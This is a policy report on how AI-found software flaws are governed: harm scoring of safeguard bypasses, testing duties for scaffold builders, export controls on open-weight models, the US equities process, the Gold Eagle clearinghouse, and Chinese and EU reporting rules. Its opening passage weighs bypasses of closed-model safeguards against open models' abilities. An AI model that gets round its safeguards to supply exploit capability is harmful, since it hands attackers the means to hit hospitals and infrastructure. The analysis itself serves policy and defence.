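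Anthropic has drafted a scale to measure the harm from a bypass. A bypass scores zero if a public tool could produce the same result in a reasonable time, with a similar scaffold and no extra expert help. On this scale, a bypass of a closed model becomes less serious whenever somebody publishes a stronger open one. Before withdrawing Fable 5 over a bypass today, a government would have to show that the bypass gave attackers more than GLM-5.3 already does.

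### A duty to test the whole system

Riegler and colleagues think the duty to assess a system should fall on whoever controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. In their experiment, that is the person who builds the scaffold. They argue that the EU's AI Act, which assigns duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors, has no role that clearly describes someone who builds a scaffold around another company's model.

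Their proposal suits the example scanner well because only the firm that sells it knows how the five stages fit together. The company that hosts the model sees separate requests, and the hospital group sees a report. A regulator could require the firm to test the complete scanner on a practice network before selling it, compare the results with those of free tools, and repeat the test whenever it changed the model. Repeating the test matters because a better model could make stage 4 far more powerful without any change to the firm's own code.

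The legal gap may be narrower for this scanner than the paper suggests. The firm sells a finished AI system under its own name, so it would probably count as a provider under the AI Act. But the act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, and under its preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure. The scanner would probably escape those duties, and the EU has in any case postponed most of them until December 2027 or later.

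The duty would do much less to stop attackers. The people behind the recent British attacks used scaffolds that professionals had written for authorised tests, and the spies of 2025 built their own. Neither group would have filed an assessment. Free scaffolds are the hardest case, because a volunteer who publishes one can foresee misuse but cannot control it afterwards. A costly testing duty might lead volunteers to stop publishing tools that defenders use. The duty would be easier to justify for firms that sell a working product and know who their customers are.

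### Where export controls can still act

The American export exemption for published software is easy to meet. Under section 734.7 of the export regulations, the owner only has to make the software available to the public without restricting its further distribution. Posting it on an open website is enough. The White House's framework for testing models reportedly also excludes open models.

Since 2020, the export exemption has excluded certain files that a 3D printer can turn directly into a gun, so anyone who wants to post them needs a licence. The Commerce Department could try to write a similar exclusion for models that write exploits. Such a rule would face free speech objections and would be hard to enforce against Moonshot and Z.ai, which are based in China.

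In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Such a chokepoint has to come before publication or involve something users need besides the weights.

Governments could regulate access to the computing power needed to run open-weight models. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's memory. Most users would have to rent machines, and a government could require cloud companies to verify their customers' identities. This would be less effective against people who steal access. 日本時事新聞 mentions reports of attackers running open-weight models in hijacked cloud accounts. The checks also wouldn't apply to smaller models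 that people can run on their own computers.

A government could also try to stop developers of open models from learning from closed models. Graphistry's researchers suggested that Z.ai might have made GLM-5.2 by distilling GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. If the researchers are right, limits on bulk use of closed models would also slow the development of open ones. But nobody appears to have shown how much of GLM-5.2's ability came from distillation.

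### The House report on Chinese models

In a report dated 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives raised concerns that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, are building on Chinese open-weight models. The Record covered the report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs accept that the models are cheap, capable and easy to adapt, but consider them a security risk that companies would need years to remove. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want the United States to develop more open models of its own.

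A ban on this kind of use could reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers, and it would keep any hidden weaknesses in the models out of important systems. It wouldn't make hacking harder, because federal contracting rules don't affect which models criminals use. It could even take a cheap tool away from defenders. If the example scanner ran on GLM-5.3, the firm might have to rebuild it before an American power company could use it, while attackers kept using GLM-5.3 against that company.

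Governments without a frontier laboratory see the matter differently. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as a hedge against another sudden loss of American models, but warn that this hedge is more vulnerable to politics than people assume. For example, Washington could cut off the European hospital group's access to a closed American model. If the group chose a Chinese open model instead, it would keep the software but might have trouble connecting it to an American supplier that had to avoid such models.

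### China's draft export list

China may also restrict what its companies release. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas. The draft does not cover foreigners who use a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Lutnick's letter, by contrast, treated such access as an export.

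The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or research papers, so GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 would stay available. It offers a simplified licence for open-source exports that do need approval. This seems to leave Beijing some power over unpublished models. If the ministry used that power to hold back a future GLM, it would slow the spread of hacking ability more than any American restriction on a closed model.

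The ministry may not want to. It said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and free models have won Chinese companies customers all over the world, but it also listed preventing misuse among its aims. ChinaTalk reported in October that exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance until a final list takes effect.

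## How the US government handles the flaws it learns of

The US government sometimes learns of a software flaw before the maker does, because its own hackers look for flaws and companies and researchers report them. Since 2010 it has had a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for its own use. In July 2026 it launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to speed up the repair of flaws that AI finds. The NSA has a role in both, but no public document explains how the two interact.

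### Keeping a flaw or disclosing it

The White House published the current charter for the equities process in November 2017. A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The charter treats a flaw as publicly known once the product's maker is aware of it, even if few others are. The charter excludes errors in setting up a system, so a hospital's unchanged factory password would not qualify.

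An Equities Review Board makes the decisions. Its members come from the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, the CIA, the White House budget office and the office of the Director of National Intelligence. The NSA is part of the Defense Department and also runs the board's secretariat. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, an article in a security newsletter, sets out the steps:

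1. The agency that found the flaw describes it to the secretariat and recommends disclosing or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day.
3. They have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
4. If they cannot agree, the board votes.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to tell the maker. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders every year, or within a day of learning that criminals or foreign spies are using the flaw.

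Under the charter, the board should consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether customers would install a fix. It should weigh these against the flaw's value for intelligence, police or military work, and consider whether another method would work. It should also consider relations with industry and other countries. The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw.

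These criteria are sensible but hard to apply. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist who now runs the consultancy Luta Security, told Zero Day that even software makers struggle to judge the risk. They may know their direct customers but not who has built the code into a medical device or a cash machine.

The board does not review every flaw, because the charter makes exceptions for agreements with partners and for sensitive operations. The details are in a classified annex. According to Zero Day, agencies don't have to submit flaws that they buy under a non-disclosure agreement or get from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. They only report these to the board's chair and tell the other members how many there are. The exception for purchases is a particular problem because a seller wants a non-disclosure agreement when it plans to sell the same flaw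 to other customers, so the unreviewed flaws include some that other buyers probably have.

A flaw that the government keeps secret can also leak. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published an NSA exploit for Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, reportedly after the NSA warned it, but many organisations had not installed the fix. In May the WannaCry ransomware used the exploit to spread around the world and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts.

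### Thirty-nine disclosures in a year

The U.S. Code requires the Director of National Intelligence to send Congress a classified report on the review process every year. The report must give the number of flaws that agencies submitted, disclosed and excluded from review. A public appendix must give the number disclosed and the number that makers are known to have fixed. If an intelligence agency significantly changes how it decides which flaws to submit, it must tell the intelligence committees within 30 days. Only these reporting duties are set by law, so a president can change the rest of the process.

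The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports 39 disclosures for fiscal 2023, 29 of them new submissions and 10 that the board had considered in earlier years. The office could not say how many of these flaws the makers had fixed, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. When Senator Ron Wyden published the appendix in January 2025, it was the only one available, although the reporting requirement goes back to 2018.

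Officials used to say the government discloses more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviews. If that was still true in 2023, when it disclosed 29 new flaws, agencies would have kept about three new ones. But this estimate leaves out the exempt flaws, and the ten older cases show that the government had been holding at least ten flaws from previous years. A count also treats all flaws alike, though one flaw in Windows can matter more than dozens in obscure products. Wyden's office complained that the public cannot tell how often the agencies that hack outvote those responsible for defence.

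AI could lead agencies to disclose more flaws or fewer. A 2017 RAND study of one private collection of zero-days found that they typically lasted about seven years. If thousands of people can now ask a model to search the same code, somebody else will probably find a flaw sooner, which is a reason to disclose it under the charter. But AI also lets the NSA find more flaws, and the agency may want to keep more of them. Jason Healey of Columbia University told Zero Day that the Trump administration might reverse the default, so that agencies would keep a flaw unless they had a reason to disclose it.

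### What happens to a report at Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in consultation with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026. The Treasury manages it, with contributions from CISA and the Pentagon, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Companies take part voluntarily, and officials have not published a full list of participants. WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, says in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* that it is taking part.

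Gold Eagle relies on an existing platform called VINCE, where people who find flaws can discuss them with software makers. VINCE belongs to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated disclosures since 1988. Accounts differ on which system receives reports first. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* says reports go to VINCE, anonymously if the sender wishes, and then to Gold Eagle. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) says Gold Eagle receives AI-generated reports and sends selected ones to VINCE.

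CISA's later guidance fits the second account better. It tells people to keep using VINCE for "traditional vulnerability disclosure", according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. An AI-found flaw therefore probably follows this path:

1. A participant reports a flaw that its model has found. The clearinghouse also runs its own searches with closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos.
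2. Gold Eagle's software merges duplicate reports, and the clearinghouse checks that the flaw is real.
3. Government and industry engineers decide which flaws are most urgent.
4. Selected reports go to VINCE, where CERT/CC and the finder can work with the software's maker.
5. The maker writes a fix, and Gold Eagle passes information about it to agencies and infrastructure operators.

Nobody has explained publicly what happens to reports that Gold Eagle doesn't select. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists other unanswered questions, including whether participating software makers have promised to write fixes and how long findings will stay among participants.

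The White House said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws. It does not appear to have published how many the clearinghouse has received, confirmed or helped to fix since then. Moussouris had urged the government to record repair times before Gold Eagle started, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it had helped.

### Deadlines for installing fixes

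Gold Eagle cannot make anyone install a fix, but CISA can give orders to federal civilian agencies. On 10 June, CISA (2026) announced Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which updates and combines two older directives.

The deadline depends on whether the machine is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, whether an attacker can automate everything from reconnaissance to exploitation, and whether the exploit gives partial or total control. The table condenses the sixteen combinations of these four factors in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

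| Machine and attack | No known attacks, partial control | No known attacks, total control | Known attacks, partial control | Known attacks, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, hard to automate | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 14 days | 14 days |
| Not exposed, can be automated | 60 days | 60 days | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Exposed, hard to automate | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
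| Exposed, can be automated | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |

Suppose a flaw gives an attacker total control, the attack can be automated, and nobody is known to have used it. Under CISA's directive, a federal veterans' hospital would have three days to fix the flaw on a public booking server and 60 days on an internal server. If the attack were hard to automate, the hospital would have 14 days for the public server and could leave the internal one unfixed until its next major upgrade. As AI agents automate more kinds of attack, more flaws should fall under the shorter deadlines, even if CISA doesn't change the directive.

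Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, an essay by Moussouris, objects that a central body cannot set one order of repairs for both a hospital and a bank, because the answers to at least two of the four questions depend on the organisation. That is true of the question about how much harm a broken machine would do to its owner. But the problem is smaller for federal agencies, because CISA publishes answers to every question except whether the machine is exposed.

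The directive's reach is a bigger limitation. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) excludes national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems, and it does not bind private hospitals. Even three days may be too long, and a deadline for installing a fix cannot help before the fix exists. In March the security firm Mandiant found that exploits appeared an average of seven days before the fixes, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

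### Could the NSA use a reported flaw?

A flaw report would also be most useful to a spy before a fix exists. The NSA publicly supports disclosure, and the day after Gold Eagle launched, it joined CISA and agencies from three other countries in issuing advice on how to run disclosure programmes, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. But the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, and it has a say in how the clearinghouse works.

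It is unclear from public information whether a flaw reported to Gold Eagle enters the equities process. Under the charter, this seems to depend on whom the finder told first. If the maker already knows, the flaw counts as publicly known and the board has no role. If only Gold Eagle knows, the flaw appears to meet the test for review, unless the finder's agreement with the government falls under one of the exceptions for partners.

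Most reports probably bypass the board. CISA and CERT/CC coordinate hundreds of outsiders' reports a year, far more than the 39 disclosures in fiscal 2023, so ordinary reports evidently do not wait for a vote. This speeds up disclosure but does not prevent intelligence agencies from using the flaws. The equities process determines whether the government tells the maker about a flaw, and it does not forbid the NSA to use the flaw while the maker works on a fix.

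The executive order does not forbid it either. Section 3 requires confidentiality and limits on use when a developer lends the government a powerful model, but section 2(d) has no similar protection for a company that hands over a list of unrepaired flaws (Federal Register).

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 comes closest to prohibiting the government from using companies' flaw reports for spying. Federal agencies may use information that companies share under the act "solely" for listed purposes, such as protecting computers, preventing serious harm and prosecuting certain crimes. The act can cover information about security flaws, and its list does not include foreign intelligence. A company could therefore argue that the NSA may not use its report for spying. The NSA might reply that breaking into a foreign hacking group's server protects American computers.

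The act may not apply to every report, however. K&L Gates warns that the act's protections are conditional, and that sending a report through a university's platform may not count as sharing it with the federal government. The act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. If it lapses, its limits still cover information that companies shared while it was in force, but not new reports.

The law firm K&L Gates raises another concern about Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC. The institute is a federally funded research centre, which has to be independent and free of conflicts of interest so that companies can trust it with secrets. But such centres must also fully disclose their affairs to their sponsor, which in this case is the Defense Department. The firm says this may interact in "complex ways" with companies' expectations of confidentiality, but it does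 not claim that the NSA reads the flaw reports CERT/CC receives.

The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* quotes no promise that intelligence agencies will not exploit reported flaws, though an unpublished agreement may contain one. Officials have spoken about preventing leaks, which is a different problem.

The NSA would have some reason not to exploit the reported flaws. A flaw the maker is about to fix has limited use for long-term spying, although a single break-in can be enough to install something that survives the fix. If companies learned that the agency had used their reports, many would stop sending them. Gold Eagle could even improve the equities process, because when an outsider reports a flaw the government has been keeping, the board learns that others can find it too. But an agency using that flaw would have a reason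 to want the report ranked low, and no public rule requires it to stay out of the ranking.

The government has written a suitable rule before. In 2020 CISA ordered civilian agencies to accept reports about flaws in their own internet-facing systems, and forbade them to submit those reports to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process "or any similar process". Gold Eagle could adopt that wording and add a ban on using a reported flaw before the fix is released. This would barely restrict the NSA if it has no plans to use reported flaws before they are fixed, and it would give companies a written promise to rely on.

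### Why have a clearinghouse at all?

The best argument for Gold Eagle is that fixing flaws now takes much longer than finding them. According to Luta Security, software makers had fixed only 97 of the nearly 1,600 valid flaws on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, about 6 per cent. The dashboard had not been updated for weeks, so the number fixed was probably higher, but the backlog was still large. Much of the work of clearing such backlogs falls to volunteers who maintain open-source software. If ten companies scan the same program and find the same flaw, one checked report with a suggested fix is far more useful to a volunteer than ten unchecked ones.

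Gold Eagle is likely to save less on scanning, because it can only coordinate its participants. Researchers elsewhere will keep scanning what they like. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that a more realistic aim was to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security firm Chainguard, thinks organisations have already become much better at separating real flaws from AI's mistakes, but he sees an important role for the government in telling people about flaws and what to do about them. The government may also know which industries foreign hackers are preparing to attack, which would help it decide what needs fixing first.

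Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding security firm Corridor, sees no need for the clearinghouse. The Linux Foundation, Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat have recently started their own coordination projects. Congress also gave CISA the job of warning people about flaws. The Trump administration has since cut the agency's staff, and Stamos would rather rebuild it. He has a good point about trust, since researchers have worked with CERT/CC for decades and have no such relationship with the Treasury. Using VINCE preserves some of that trust. But Moussouris says CERT/CC lacks the analysts for a programme of this size, and without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months.

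A collection of unrepaired flaws is also an obvious target for thieves. Moussouris argues that they would have little reason to break into a thousand software companies when one database holds the flaws of them all. Officials told The Record that they were building a way to distribute reports without leaks, but Luta Security notes that CISA left access keys for its own cloud systems in a public code repository for six months. Some of the risk would exist without Gold Eagle, since AI companies and the private projects hold similar lists. The clearinghouse could reduce its share of the risk by deleting technical details once a fix is out, and by leaving a report with the software's maker when it doesn't need national coordination.

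The number of companies that take part may depend on their liability. The 2015 act protects companies from lawsuits over information they share properly and exempts that information from public records requests. A senior official told reporters that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the act were not renewed. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration agency, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail about how the government would protect companies that report. Lawyers at Wiley suggest that participation contracts could fill part of the gap. Such contracts can require the government to keep information confidential, but they cannot prevent lawsuits from customers who never signed them.

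### Where the example scanner's find would go

Suppose the example scanner finds an unknown flaw in the hospital group's booking software, which hundreds of other hospitals also use. No general American law requires the scanner's maker to report it to anyone. Gold Eagle is voluntary, and BOD 26-04 applies to agencies that run affected software, not to companies that find flaws in it. Other American rules require some companies to report security incidents, and makers of medical devices have duties about flaws in their own products. Finding a flaw in somebody else's software does not normally trigger either. (China and the European Union do make some companies report flaws to the authorities.)

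The firm's contract requires it to report the flaw to its customer, the hospital group, and may restrict whom else it can tell. If the hospital group agrees, the firm should usually go straight to the maker of the booking software, which also takes the flaw outside the equities process. If the maker does not answer, the firm can report the flaw through VINCE. CERT/CC normally publishes a flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker, whether or not there is a fix, which limits how long anyone can withhold the report.

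If the firm tells only Gold Eagle, the government learns of the flaw before the maker does, and no published deadline requires the clearinghouse to pass it on. If its contract allowed, the firm could also sell the flaw to an American intelligence agency under a non-disclosure agreement. The Equities Review Board would not review a flaw sold this way, and the hospital group's other suppliers and the hundreds of other hospitals might not hear of it for years.

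## Mandatory vulnerability reporting in China and the European Union

China and the European Union require software makers to report some flaws to the authorities, while American law mostly leaves that decision to the company. Since September 2021, makers in China have had two days to report a flaw in their product, even if no one has used it in an attack. Since September 2026, makers that sell in the EU have had 24 hours to send a first warning, but only about severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already using. This difference in what must be reported matters more now that an AI tool can find hundreds of flaws in a week.

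### China's two-day rule

The Chinese rule comes from regulations issued in July 2021 by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), the Ministry of Public Security (which runs the police) and the Cyberspace Administration. The regulations cover companies in China that make or operate hardware and software, and anyone there who looks for flaws. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reprints the full text in machine translation.

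A maker that learns of a flaw in its own product must check it and assess the possible harm. Within two days it must send the MIIT the product's name, model and version, and the flaw's technical characteristics. It must also fix the flaw promptly and warn affected users. If the flaw is in a component from another supplier, it must tell that supplier immediately.

Researchers have no clear duty to report to the state, which only "encourages" them to do so. But the regulations restrict what else they can do with a flaw:

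- They may not publish it before the maker offers a fix, unless the ministries agree.
- They may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.
- They may not supply tools made for exploiting flaws in ways that endanger networks.
- During major national events they need the police ministry's consent to publish anything about a flaw.

When a researcher privately tells the maker about a flaw, as good practice requires, the maker has two days to report it to the ministry, so the ministry learns of the flaw even if the researcher does not report it.

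Some descriptions of China's reporting duty are broader than the rule itself. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, applies the two-day deadline to network operators, which could include a hospital. The law firm Han Kun lists it as a duty of product makers. The translated rule supports Han Kun's reading, because it requires operators only to verify and repair flaws in their own systems.

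The best-known case shows that this distinction may give a company little protection. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a researcher at the Chinese company Alibaba, privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation. Alibaba did not make Log4j, a free logging program that the foundation's volunteers maintain and a vast number of other products include. A month later the MIIT suspended Alibaba's cloud business from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not told the ministry about the flaw promptly. Scott and colleagues could not establish whether the ministry relied on the new regulations or on a clause in the partnership contract. If Alibaba had reported the flaw to the ministry within two days, the ministry would have known about it nearly two weeks before people began discussing it on security forums.

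### How reports reach the security services

The stated purpose of the regulations is to manage the discovery, reporting, repair and publication of flaws, and to prevent risks to network security. According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the MIIT similarly described an earlier version as a way to carry out China's Cybersecurity Law and strengthen the management of vulnerabilities, and neither text mentions espionage.

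*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), another Atlantic Council report, traces where vulnerability reports go after they reach the MIIT. The regulations require the ministry's platform to pass them to a police centre and to CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team, which runs a vulnerability database and shares its contents with partner organisations. Those partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. They also include Topsec, a military contractor linked to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem, and a university centre that researches both attack and defence.

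These published rules and membership lists are good evidence that intelligence officers can see the reports. The evidence that officers use the reports for attacks is weaker. Cary and Del Rosso plausibly infer that hacking organisations would be negligent to ignore such a supply. They also point to a 2022 report in which Microsoft found Chinese state groups using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of the regulations. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) took Microsoft's report as a sign that fears of stockpiling had probably come true. But Microsoft had less than a year of data, and nobody appears to have publicly traced a particular flaw from a mandatory report to an attack.

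China's intelligence services also get flaws from older sources, for which the evidence is stronger. The Ministry of State Security runs a separate database with 151 partner companies, which agree to supply flaws as a condition of membership. A top-tier partner must employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso calculate that the partners together must submit at least 1,955 flaws a year. In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found that the ministry had probably delayed publishing serious flaws while its hackers used them.

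Hacking contests may also supply the Chinese government with vulnerabilities. Insurance Journal (2025) describes leaked chat records from i-Soon, a Chinese security contractor, that mention a request to the police ministry for zero-days from the Tianfu Cup contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, an Atlantic Council fellow who studied the records, called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for that ministry.

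The 2021 regulations therefore added to a supply of flaws that China already had. The additions were flaws that companies find in their own products or hear about from outsiders, which the state had previously learned of only if someone chose to report them.

The system probably helps defenders too. Cary and Del Rosso think that security companies with access to the MIIT's platform could learn to detect an attack before a fix exists, though they could not confirm how much those companies see. The ministry also has a team that helps mobile app makers fix flaws. Foreign companies seem to benefit less. At least one that reported its own flaws said it received no reports in return about flaws others had found in its products.

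CNCERT/CC also published only ten flaws in industrial control systems in its database in 2022, compared with a few hundred a year from 2018 to 2020. It may have been waiting for manufacturers to fix other flaws before publishing them. But if the MIIT had told the manufacturers about those flaws, more fixes should have appeared.

Many people expected the regulations to frighten Chinese researchers out of reporting flaws to foreign companies, and Scott and colleagues found no clear sign of this in the public credits of Apple, VMware, F5 and Red Hat. Credits at Microsoft may have fallen, but American sanctions on Chinese technology companies at about the same time could explain the change. The data ended within a year of the regulations taking effect, so a slower decline would not have shown up.

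### What Europe requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for almost any product with software in it. Most of the rules apply from December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. These duties also cover products already on the market, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide to the act. A maker that sold a program in 2025 must therefore report if it learns today that somebody is attacking the program.

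Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers*, an annotated copy of the law, defines a flaw as "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. A "severe incident" is a security failure that threatens important data or functions, or lets malicious code into the product or its users' networks. One example is an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel a maker uses to send updates.

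| Deadline | Actively exploited flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after the maker becomes aware | Early warning, with the EU countries where the product is on sale, if known | The same, and whether the maker suspects a deliberate attack |
| 72 hours after the maker becomes aware | The product, the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and what users can do | The nature of the incident, a first assessment, and what users can do |
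| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the 72-hour report |

The maker files each report once, on a platform run by the EU agency ENISA. The report normally goes at the same time to ENISA and to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) in the country where the company makes most of its product security decisions. An American company without an EU office reports to the team in the country where its authorised representative is based. If it has no representative, it uses the country of its importer, then that of its distributor, then the one where most of its users are. The national team then forwards the report to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold.

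The maker must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. According to *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the maker can do this according to risk and without a public announcement. If the maker is too slow, the national team can warn users itself.

### Who else could use the reports

Most reports will arrive before a fix exists. Research cited by Mosk found that a previously unknown flaw stays unrepaired for a median of 9 days, and an average of 34, after someone detects an attack on it. During that time, the act gives ENISA and up to 27 national teams information about the flaw.

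In October 2023, while the act was still a draft, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that its reporting rule would give government agencies a live list of unrepaired flaws, which spies could misuse and criminals could steal. *Policy Pulse* made a similar objection in July 2026, arguing that telling a government about an ongoing attack is fundamentally different from privately telling the company that can fix the flaw.

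The final act has several safeguards. The 72-hour report needs only "general information" about the flaw, and the full description is not due until after a fix or workaround exists. ENISA's rules for the platform must restrict information about unrepaired flaws to people who need to know it. The national team that first receives a report can delay forwarding it, for example if a fix is due shortly or the maker is still working with the person who found the flaw. It must give ENISA its reasons and say when it expects to share the report.

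On 11 December 2025, the European Commission adopted more detailed rules on such delays, according to its *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Neither the European Parliament nor the member states' governments objected, according to Commission minutes.

In rarer cases, even ENISA receives only an outline: the product, the general nature of the exploit, and the fact that somebody raised security grounds. The maker has to invoke one of three grounds for this:

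- as far as anyone knows, attackers have used the flaw in only one EU country;
- sharing the report would harm that country's essential interests;
- sharing it would itself create an immediate and serious risk.

These safeguards protect better against theft than against spying. A thief who broke into the platform would find few complete descriptions of unrepaired flaws, although the name of a product and the type of flaw might be enough for a good AI model to start searching. The experts' letter had asked for a ban on national agencies using reported flaws for their own hacking, but the articles on reporting do not include one. The EU limits the damage by requiring reports only of flaws that are already being exploited. At least one attacker already knows of each of these flaws, and the longer a government keeps one secret, the more of its own citizens that attacker can reach.

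### The first months of European reporting

ENISA opened the platform just in time. In July, *Policy Pulse* complained that no outsiders had been able to test it. cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA Published the List of Coordinating CSIRTs for All 27 Member States* (2026) reports that companies learned on 4 September, a week before the duty to report began, which national teams would receive their reports. ENISA released the user manual on 10 September.

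The main European platform accepts only mandatory reports for now. The act also lets anyone report a flaw voluntarily, but ENISA has postponed that function to a later phase and set no date, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. Independent researchers therefore cannot use the platform yet, though they can still contact a maker or a national team directly.

ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page records an upgrade on 4 November, and the agency was still updating its instructions afterwards. The page does not give the number of reports received, so it is too early to tell whether companies are meeting the deadlines or whether the warnings have stopped any attacks. ENISA's first report on trends is not due until September 2028, and the act requires the agency to send it to a group of national officials but does not require publication.

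### Five hundred flaws in a week

Suppose the example scanner finds 500 unknown flaws in a hospital booking program in one week, and nobody has used any of them in an attack. The program's maker sells it in China and the EU. A researcher working alone has found some of the same flaws.

| | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the booking program | Reports all 500 within two days of learning of them | Reports nothing until it learns of an attack, and then only the flaw involved |
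| Maker of the scanner | No duty for a US firm working outside China; a Chinese firm would face the same limits as a researcher | No duty; may report voluntarily |
| Independent researcher | If in China, may tell the booking program's maker, but normally may not publish before a fix or tell other foreigners | No duty; may report voluntarily |

If the scanner's maker sent all 500 findings at once, the booking company would have to file a report with the MIIT about every six minutes, day and night, to meet the deadline, leaving little time to check which findings were real. Scott and colleagues note that the regulations set no minimum severity, and they doubted in 2022 that the ministry could handle the volume of reports. The regulations also don't specify how they apply to multinational companies, so a foreign maker might be unsure whether it has to report, though Cary and Del Rosso found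 that some foreign firms do.

In the EU, the scanner's own exploits do not trigger the reporting requirement, because the hospital group gave permission and the test was not malicious. The act's preamble also says that flaws found in good-faith testing should not require a report. Suppose a criminal then exploits one of the 500 flaws, and the maker learns of it at noon on a Monday. The maker must send an early warning by noon on Tuesday and a fuller report by noon on Thursday, but it does not have to report the other 499. From December 2027, the act will also require makers to deal effectively with flaws in the products it covers and to tell suppliers about flaws in their components, whether or not anyone has exploited those flaws.

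The scanner's American maker does not have to report to either authority about the booking program. It would have to report in the EU if criminals exploited a flaw in the scanner itself. China's regulations, read literally, would stop a Chinese competitor from sending the stage 5 report to the European hospital group, because the group is a foreign organisation and did not make the booking program. The competitor could hardly sell this service abroad if it had to leave out every new flaw.

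AI therefore affects the two systems differently, because the number of mandatory reports grows with the number of flaws that makers learn of in China, but with the number that attackers use in the EU. At Glasswing members' pre-launch rate of 1.4 per cent, attackers would use about seven of the 500 flaws in the first month. If the maker noticed every attack, it would have to file about seven reports in the EU, compared with 500 in China. Seven reports are much easier to act on, and they cover the flaws that need fixing first. China's rule has the advantage of warning the government before anyone is attacked, but the warning does little for defence if the ministry can't help to fix 500 flaws, and it would also give a hacking agency 500 flaws it could possibly exploit.

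### 360's discovery agent

360 Digital Security Group, part of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, has announced an AI "Vulnerability Discovery Agent", according to Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos*. The company said in early 2026 that the agent had found close to 1,000 previously unknown flaws, including some in Microsoft Office and in OpenClaw, an open-source framework for AI agents.

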